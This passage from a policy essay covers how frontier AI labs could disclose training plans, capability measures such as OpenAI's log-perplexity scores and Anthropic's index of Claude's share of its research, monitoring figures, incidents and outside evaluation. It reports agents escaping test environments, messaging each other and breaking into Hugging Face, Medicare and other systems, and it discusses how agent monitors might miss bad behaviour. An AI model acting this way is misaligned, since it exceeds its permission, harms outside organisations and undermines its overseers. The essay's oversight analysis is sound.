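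Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, don't substitute for these measurements because no single benchmark covers the whole period from GPT-2 to today's models. Once models solve nearly all the problems, the score can barely rise, however much the models improve. OpenAI says that by the time of GPT-4, models had reached close to the maximum score on most of the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that it would make little sense to give those older models most of today's tests.

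Labs have also been slow to publish the results they do have. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as Transformer reported.

### What to disclose before and during training

A lab could start publishing information before the model even exists. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess risks "before and during training", and to share with trusted bodies, such as their own governments, the details they couldn't publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what that might include:

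| What the lab discloses | What others can do with it | Reason to hold it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the training run will start and end | Schedule safety tests and prepare defences | Rivals learn when a product may arrive |
| How much computing power it will use | Check it against legal thresholds and estimate capability | Rivals learn about costs and performance |
| What the training data contains | Look for risky material, such as biological sequences | Rivals learn about valuable sources, and copyright holders may sue |
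| Expected capabilities and risks | Prepare, and later compare the forecast with the result | Rivals learn about performance |
| Where the data centre is and who owns it | Confirm that nobody is training a frontier model in secret | Attackers may learn where to aim |
| Security measures | Judge how easily someone could steal the model | Attackers may learn about weaknesses |

Belfield would also have the lab name the teams that will test the model and say how many weeks they will get. Anyone could later check whether the testers got that time. During training, the lab would explain how it is watching for surprises, because nobody can predict a model's abilities exactly from what goes into it.

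The length of a training run, its computing power, the amount of data and the capabilities the lab expects are more useful together than separately, because the first three should all be roughly in proportion to the expected capabilities. If a lab forecasts a modest model from an enormous run, a regulator has good reason to ask why.

Microsoft has published some of this information for one model. In October 2026 it announced that it had pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips over 38 days in August and September, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* (2026). That is 608,000 chip-days, or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations if each chip averaged 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (a round number for illustration). The model was still unfinished at the time of the announcement, so outsiders learned about it before release, but too late to prepare for the main training run.

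Belfield doesn't think the paperwork would be much of a burden, because a company planning such an expensive run already has the information. He is less definite about who should get it. He suggests that the lab tell the public only whether its security meets its commitments, and give the government the details. Hiding the location of the largest data centres may be pointless, since their power supply is often visible in satellite images. For most other items, he says companies and governments have to weigh the commercial harm of disclosure against the public benefit.

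It seems reasonable for labs to publish less precise forecasts than they give to governments and outside testers. A school or a job centre could prepare using the month of a likely release and a rough description of what the model will do, without knowing the exact computing power. Governments and outside testers need exact figures to check whether the lab's forecast makes sense.

A regulator that tracked only computing power, even with exact figures, would miss the gains from labs' continuing discovery of ways to get more from the same chips. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that a large part of the recent acceleration comes from such efficiency gains.

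### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that does capture those gains. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discloses how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text. Labs usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times. Pachocki wants labs to use the measure to compare models and, eventually, to agree on a level they won't pass until they can monitor AI better.

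Labs build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The result is called the base model. In post-training, the lab uses methods such as reinforcement learning to train the base model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. OpenAI's figures are for the base model.

The lab computes log-perplexity on text that it kept out of training. It records the probability p that the model gave to each token based on the tokens before it, then averages −ln p over all the tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

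Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The values of −ln p are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03. The 10% token accounts for about three-quarters of the total. Perplexity is e raised to the average, or 2.8 here. A model that could only narrow every choice to ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

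Converting OpenAI's log-perplexity scores to perplexities requires knowing the base of the logarithm, and conventions differ. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of online notes, uses base 2. But OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, the quantity that developers minimise in training, and ZeroEntropy, an AI company, explains that developers calculate this loss with natural logarithms. OpenAI's scores therefore probably use natural logarithms too, which would make GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 a perplexity of 2.7 and a recent model's score of 0.76 a perplexity of 2.1. With base 2, the perplexities would be 2.0 and 1.7.

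| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (natural log) | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" hacking and mathematics |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
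| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences look small because they are averages over every token, including the easy ones. The geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

The most striking result in the table is in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki says that answers began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

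A falling score can be a sign that new abilities are coming, but it doesn't show which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded to the graph by pointing out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance. He matched abilities to scores after seeing both, using only a handful of models at one company. The link is suggestive, but much too weak for a public health agency to predict from it whether the next model will be good at biology.

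### Why the score can mislead

The biggest gap is that the score leaves out post-training. A model that reasons step by step before answering can do far more than one that doesn't, but this reasoning doesn't improve the base model's score. Mowshowitz points out that on OpenAI's own graph, the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone watching only this graph would have thought OpenAI was making hardly any progress while it was developing reasoning models.

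The flat stretch fits what outsiders could see at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Continuing the old trend would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. OpenAI put its effort elsewhere, so one would expect little change in a measure of pretraining.

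#### Tokens and test text

Scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character text equally well, so that −ln p adds up to 200 for each. If one model's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 200, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00. Labs can avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters, which gives 0.20 for both.

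OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary when it released GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. Larger vocabularies tend to produce fewer, longer tokens. Without a correction, the switch would probably make the later models look worse than they are, so the flat stretch may hide some progress. OpenAI could settle this by publishing scores per character.

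The choice of text also matters. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures how well models predict 546 different kinds of text, because a single held-out collection mixes many kinds together. OpenAI's figures come from one narrow source, a fixed snapshot of its own code. Pachocki chose it because the company relies on it most, and he concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2. A lab could improve this score by training on more code, without making its models much better at anything else.

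A low perplexity score also doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For example, a model that predicts buggy code well has learned where programmers put bugs.

#### The shape of the curve

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out text. A few unusual files can move the average of a small sample, and a model may improve on those files for reasons unrelated to general ability. The large fall since GPT-5.2 is less likely than the small wiggles to be an accident. Repeating the measurement on a second set of text, preferably not code, would be a much better test than arguing over the graph.

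Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Some tokens are unpredictable even in principle, such as the name a programmer happens to pick for a variable. This makes equal steps hard to compare. Here is how much of the avoidable error (the part of the score above the floor) two similar steps would remove, with two invented floors:

| Step | If the floor is 0.30 | If the floor is 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
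| 0.99 to 0.91 | 12% | 21% |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 15% | 44% |

Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly as models approach its floor, while each small gain brings a larger jump in intelligence. If he is right, the graph could look most reassuring when models are changing fastest.

These problems mostly affect comparisons between labs or between distant generations of models. They matter less when one lab compares its newest models on the same text. Mowshowitz wants every frontier lab to publish its scores, even if they aren't comparable at first, because the trend within one family of models is already informative. That seems right, provided readers see the scores alongside some measure of what finished models can do.

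Microsoft tested its own model, MAI-Base-2, on OpenAI's dataset. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. Microsoft's AI chief still cautions that labs' scores aren't directly comparable. Sharing the text removes one obstacle to comparison, but differences in tokenizers and training data remain.

### How much of the research Claude does

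OpenAI's score improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. Outsiders can't check his explanation from the graph, because the score would be the same whether people or AI systems had done the research.

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had addressed the missing half. Its main figure is an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August 2026, which work out as follows:

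| Level | What the AI does | Share of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then solves it and deploys the solution without a person | None |
| Leads | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| Collaborates | Does large parts of a task under close direction | More than 64% |
| Lower levels | Assists, or does nothing | Less than 10% |

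In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

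So Anthropic used its own models to judge how much its models do. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The line between close direction and supervision is also blurry, and most of the work was rated just below it. If a tenth of the work rated "collaborates" should have been rated "leads", the correct index would be more than six points higher.

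A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be only rating error, but a change of a few points from one month to the next might not be real. People who don't work for Anthropic could rate a few hundred tasks and publish how often they agreed with Claude. The company plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor figures like these, which would be a good opportunity for this check.

Even a perfect index wouldn't measure how fast AI is advancing. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would then take 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. In reality, Claude also speeds up the tasks it collaborates on, while people still have to check the tasks it leads. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help is closer to what outsiders want to know, but getting it required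 an investigation inside the company.

The index and the perplexity score would be much more useful together. If a lab's score improved faster while its index stayed flat, the likely cause would be more computing power or better human ideas. If the index also rose, outsiders would have more reason to suspect that AI was speeding up its own development, which could accelerate further without a new data centre. So far, one company has published only the index and the other only the score.

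#### Monitoring and safety computing

Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it and blocked about 1 in 47,000. Agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked at least 21,000 actions. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People see about 50 of them.

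It's hard to tell whether these numbers are good. A monitor might block few actions because the agents behave well, or because it misses most of their bad behaviour. Anthropic could make the figure far more informative by planting known bad actions and reporting how many the monitor catches.

In one week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety work. The company calls this a conservative estimate and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. A lab could choose a favorable week to report, so the trend over a year would be better evidence.

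### What rivals learn

Publishing these numbers helps competitors. OpenAI says that its scores give them "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. In the Armstrong model, a close race becomes more dangerous when each team knows how capable the others are, so publishing may harm everyone, not just OpenAI.

Publishing a score of 0.76 doesn't disclose the data or methods behind it, but it does show rivals that pretraining still improves models, which was disputed in 2025. They might spend more on pretraining as a result. Anthropic's index reveals less about the company's competitive position, since a lab could automate a quarter of its research and still be behind its rivals.

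Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and become the reference point for its competitors. This may well be true. It doesn't make the figures less useful, but a lab that publishes partly to look good has less reason to publish when it is falling behind or when its progress has become alarming. Anthropic plans to release its measurements regularly, and OpenAI describes its scores as a first step. A firmer promise would fix the dates and the test text in advance, and would cover the lab's best internal model whether or not the lab planned to sell it. Outsiders would then notice if the lab failed to publish a measurement.

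Labs face a trade-off because whatever makes a score easier to compare also makes it more useful to rivals. A lab learns little from a score on another company's private code until it can run its own model on the same text. Once it does, as Microsoft did, it knows almost exactly how far behind it is.

Using a third-party evaluator would ease this problem. The evaluator could keep a secret collection of text, test every lab's best base model on it, and convert the results to scores per character. It could give governments each lab's score and tell the public only how fast the best score was improving. People would find out whether AI progress was speeding up, but no lab would find out exactly how it compared with the others. The evaluator would need access to unreleased models and security good enough to protect them.

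Nathan Calvin suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains the company's perplexity scores, though he says he has no inside information. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its scores or explain why it thinks perplexity is a poor measure. According to him, Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capabilities but hasn't named a specific alternative.

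## Sharing incidents and dangerous findings

A lab can publish figures on its progress at regular intervals, but it learns about some dangers without warning. It may discover that an agent left its test environment overnight, or that a new model can do something no earlier model could. Labs could promise to pass on three kinds of knowledge:

- An incident is an event in which a model did harm or acted outside its permission.
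- A dangerous finding is a new capability that could cause large-scale harm, or a weakness in a model's safeguards.
- A safety method is a way to make models safer, such as a better monitor.

Who should hear, and how soon, depends on the case:

| What the lab knows | Who needs it first | How soon | What disclosure could damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent got into someone else's system | The system's owner, then governments and other labs | Hours or days | The lab's position in court, and the owner's security if details come out before repairs |
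| A trick gets past a model's safeguards | Labs whose models may have the same weakness | Before the trick becomes public | Attackers could copy it |
| A model has a dangerous new ability | Governments and people who prepare defences | Before release | Attackers learn what to try, and rivals learn what is possible |
| A new monitor catches more bad behaviour | Every lab | Weeks or months | People or models could learn to evade it |

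Safety methods are the easiest to share, because a lab can usually publish them for every developer to use. Dangerous findings are harder to share, because the details needed to fix a weakness are mostly the same as those needed to exploit it. After an incident, the owner of a hacked system needs all the details immediately, while other labs mostly need to know what kind of failure to look for.

### The channels between labs

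In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement leaves out xAI and every Chinese lab.

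According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use the information they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards and testing models. This should stop a lab from using a rival's notes to build the dangerous capability they describe. But the lab still learns that the capability is possible, which may be enough to make it try.

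Outsiders know little about how much the Frontier Model Forum's members share with each other. In February 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards), and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum gave no numbers, so members might share hundreds of findings a year or only a handful, and one company might do most of the sharing.

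Labs may share information most readily when sharing also protects their business. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were using the Frontier Model Forum to exchange ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing blog post that relays a Bloomberg report.

Labs can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. A rival brings different tests and has less reason to overlook a failure, so repeating the exercise seems worthwhile. But it probably wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it covered only released models,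 and a model that OpenAI kept for internal research did most of the damage.

### Governments and legal deadlines

California requires labs to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to Mission Local, an official from that office told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The law covers only certain incidents outside evaluations, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and this attack began in an evaluation. A promise to report every unauthorised intrusion would therefore go well beyond the law.

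The EU requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, so it may not cover the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI notified the EU authorities anyway. New York's forthcoming law may be broader. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill, before lawmakers amended it, covered any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The agents' first escapes, before they had harmed any outsider, might well have met that test.

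GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from labs, hacked companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. One of those evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

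On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary guidance that covers much more than California's law does. The agencies ask labs to report "control incidents" to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the lab. The agencies also ask labs to report near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

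The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. In October it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for this, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

### Who knew what before and after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

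| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet from environments that should have been closed, and left each other messages | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, then made repairs and restarted its tests | Security leaders, who didn't grasp that agents were communicating |
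| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to their link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its models were responsible | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own | Everyone |

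OpenAI's staff had their first warning about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and a second two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A promise to share serious incidents with other labs would have done nothing in May or June, because the people in charge at OpenAI didn't yet know they had one.

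A promise with a simpler trigger might have worked. If OpenAI had promised to report any unapproved internet access by an agent, the team that saw it in late May would have had to report it, whether or not it looked serious. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule of this kind for its own staff. When monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

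For five days after announcing the intrusion, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It tried to analyse the attack with frontier AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model instead, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions. Earlier contact with OpenAI would have made the investigation easier, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack.

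After OpenAI came forward, AI executives publicly pressed it for details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but hadn't said when it would publish it. The report came out 36 days after OpenAI's first statement. That seems a reasonable wait for a full explanation, especially since OpenAI published preliminary findings first and updated them a week later. Other labs could use the preliminary findings to start checking their own systems.

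### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

Labs took much longer to discover or disclose some other incidents:

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab found it | When the lab disclosed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Told the government on 10 September |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | Told the public on 30 July |
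| Claude model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip | 18 July | Late September | Told the police in early October |

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, 84 days after it happened (TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). OpenAI learned of the breach in August, so between 10 and 40 of those days passed after it knew. It had less excuse for this part of the delay than for failing to notice the breach, because by late July it was already reviewing its agents' activity and had said publicly that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly (OpenAI, 2026). A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't check what the agent saw or close the security gap it used.

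Anthropic's first disclosure was much quicker once it started looking. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* reports that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that models had reached the internet. Anthropic published its results nine days later. It's less clear whether anyone had noticed something earlier. Members of Congress asked whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular, a security company, had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic's reply didn't address the question.

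The police tip shows the limits of a reporting deadline. Anthropic took 72 days to discover it and then told the police within about two weeks. The company would probably have met a legal deadline of 15 days from discovery, and the police would still have waited more than two months. The same deadline would have helped in Australia if OpenAI learned of the breach before 26 August. Labs therefore need to promise to look for incidents regularly and to report them quickly once they find them. Without the promise to look, a deadline gives a lab some reason not to.

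### What faster sharing would have changed

When several labs are making the same mistake, the first to notice can help the others by sharing what it found. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said that their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and these incidents happened close together. Google took around four months to confirm a breach in May by Gemini, its main AI model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, observe that once OpenAI's case was public, developers quickly found similar incidents that they hadn't known about or hadn't disclosed.

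If OpenAI had warned other labs at the end of May that agents were getting out of closed test environments, and Anthropic had then moved as fast as it did in July, Anthropic would have finished its review around 9 June. That would have been too late to prevent its April incident, but perhaps in time to prevent one in June involving an internal research model. OpenAI would also have had more reason to investigate its own systems before the Medicare breach on 18 June and the attack on Hugging Face in July.

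This may be too optimistic. In July Anthropic was responding to front-page news about a successful attack, and a private note about some odd network traffic would have been easier to ignore. Reviewers also tend to find only what they are looking for. Anthropic's July review looked for internet access during cybersecurity tests, and it missed the police tip, which a model had sent five days before the end of the period Congress asked about. In August, weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, another of its models was still submitting visa applications to a live State Department website instead of a practice copy. Hoefer reports that it submitted 20 across May and August. None went through, but the warning from Hugging Face evidently hadn't led Anthropic to fix every test that could reach outside systems.

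Still, a warning takes so little effort that it would be worth sending even if it had only a modest chance of preventing an intrusion. All four companies belonged to the Forum, and its channel was open throughout. OpenAI's timeline doesn't mention any warning to other labs before 21 July. The agreement may not have prompted one. An agent's ability to hack its way out of a test is arguably a "capability of concern", but the agreement's examples are mostly about people attacking or misusing models, and a badly built test environment doesn't fit them well. The Forum could fix this by adding a fourth category for failures to contain a lab's own agents.

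A shared collection of reports could also show patterns that no single lab sees. The TechRadar article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that four labs disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the true number above 80, but that is his own tally, and his company has a commercial interest in the problem. Even 30 cases would be enough to ask which safeguards failed most often and which caught the agents.

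### Why labs hold back

Sharing incidents should be among the easiest promises for a lab to keep while it is racing. Writing a report takes staff time but doesn't delay training, and a description of how a test environment failed doesn't help a rival build a stronger model. In the two-lab example, sharing would hardly change the payoffs from racing. The lab also benefits from other labs' reports, which help it avoid accidents that could drive away customers or lead to strict regulation.

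Legal risk is the main deterrent to sharing incidents. Hoefer points out that a useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which are the same facts a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama had subpoenaed the company. California sued later. A lab that sees this may investigate less thoroughly or write less down.

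Silence has legal risks too, because the victims may find out. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did, and in September Reuters tied OpenAI to a German website that its agents had hijacked in May, an incident the company hadn't disclosed. A lab can hide a near miss in its own systems much more easily than an intrusion into someone else's. So labs are probably least forthcoming about near misses, even though other labs could learn nearly as much from them.

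Reputation creates a similar problem. A lab that searches 141,000 test runs will find more incidents than one that searches none, and may look more dangerous as a result. Labs could reduce this effect by also publishing how many runs they searched and how. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle, since a lab can usually describe a failure without revealing how it trains its models. Competition law also seems manageable, because the Forum's lawyers designed its agreement to comply.

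GovAI wants the law to require labs to report near misses, while the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing. The Forum warns that broad legal duties would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones and discourage candour. It also worries that very short deadlines force companies to report before they understand what happened. These concerns are reasonable, though the Forum represents the companies that would have to report. The events of 2026 favour GovAI's position, because a voluntary channel had existed for more than a year and there is no public sign that it carried a warning when one would have been most useful.

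To address the concern about deadlines, a lab could send a few sentences within days, marked as provisional, and follow up with an analysis weeks later. In the first message, it might report only that agents had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, and recommend that others check theirs.

### What aviation does about blame

In the United States, pilots can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't license or punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for breaking a rule, provided the breach was inadvertent and involved no accident or crime. US law also bars people suing for damages from using the national accident board's reports as evidence. Pilots therefore have much less reason to hide a close call, though they still have a reason to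 avoid accidents.

The same line would work quite well for labs. OpenAI's observations in late May would have been protected, because as far as anyone knew at the time, the agents had harmed no outsider. The break-in at Hugging Face would not be protected, so Hugging Face could still sue and prosecutors could still investigate. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which limit the penalties for companies that report early and candidly. It would combine them with independent investigations of serious cases and follow-up to make sure that labs fix what went wrong. Without that follow-up, a lab could keep reporting the same failure without fixing it.

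Aviation's system would need changes to work for AI. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but the Forum has only six companies, so the others could often guess which one had filed a report. An AI scheme would have to rely more on legal protection and less on anonymity. It would also need to protect the staff who report, since the engineer who notices strange network traffic may not be the one who decides whether to tell anyone.

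In August, more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by Nvidia published plans for a confidential exchange of AI security incidents and near misses that no single company would control. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries run a small reporting pilot modelled on aviation, starting with an agreed list of incident types, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

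Labs can't give themselves immunity from lawsuits, so only legislatures can create a full safe harbour. But labs don't need one to warn the people their agents have harmed. OpenAI could have called the Australian government on the day it found the breach, and a lab could promise now to notify the victim within 72 hours of finding any such breach. A victim that learned when the lab found the breach could tell whether the lab had broken its promise.

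## Outside evaluators and staff who can speak

Outsiders can't check most of what labs publish about their own safety. A lab that hides a break-in has to worry that the victim will find out, but readers of Anthropic's February risk report had no way to discover that some of the company's biological weapons filters were off. A careless lab can publish a report as reassuring as a careful lab's, so disclosure is much more useful if someone with inside knowledge can say publicly when it's wrong.

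In May 2026, METR rejected Anthropic's argument for a "very low" rating of the risk from automated research. One of METR's objections was that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's November finding about the pace of Anthropic's progress suggests that this omission mattered.

But Anthropic had chosen the contents of the report METR reviewed. The report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic didn't publish, and METR didn't examine whether the company was right to leave them out. For an earlier review, Anthropic had answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. This kind of access helps a reviewer test a lab's claims, but is much less useful for finding problems the lab hasn't mentioned.

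A lab can make its problems easier to find by giving outsiders continuing access or by letting its own employees talk about what they know. Outsiders don't depend on the lab for their careers, but they often don't know where to look. Employees may know exactly where to look, but the lab can fire them.

### Amodei's proposal

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly examined models rather than the companies developing them. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, the tests covered hacking, deception and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. These arrangements were fairly loose. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR describing its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal and saying it didn't yet have formal access agreements.

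Tests before release also come too late for dangers that arise while a lab uses a model internally, as in the Hugging Face attack.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier lab give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside the lab. They would

- check that the lab follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments;
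- report incidents;
- help assess whether models act as their developers intend, looking at the training process as well as the finished model.

Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the other labs. It is the first step in a plan to slow AI development whose later steps need agreement between labs and then between countries. He put it first because nobody could trust an agreement on pace without some way to check who was keeping it.

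The practice of embedding outside evaluators in AI labs is modeled on banking, where regulators place examiners in a large bank's offices because the bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is probably that bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while embedded evaluators can only publish their findings.

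Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also do this, including the employee-like access. Specifying that level of access made his promise unusually easy to check, because people know roughly what employees can see and whom they can talk to.

### What evaluators asked for

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, three organisations that have since begun or agreed to assess labs. They set five conditions:

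1. **Independence.** The lab doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. **Range.** The lab brings in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak directly to the lab's board. The lab can redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy, and only within a time limit.
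4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators can reach unflattering conclusions without facing a lawsuit or losing their funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' data is exempt.

Without conditions like these, a lab could call almost any visitor an embedded evaluator. The signatories also warned that embedding should add to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not replace them.

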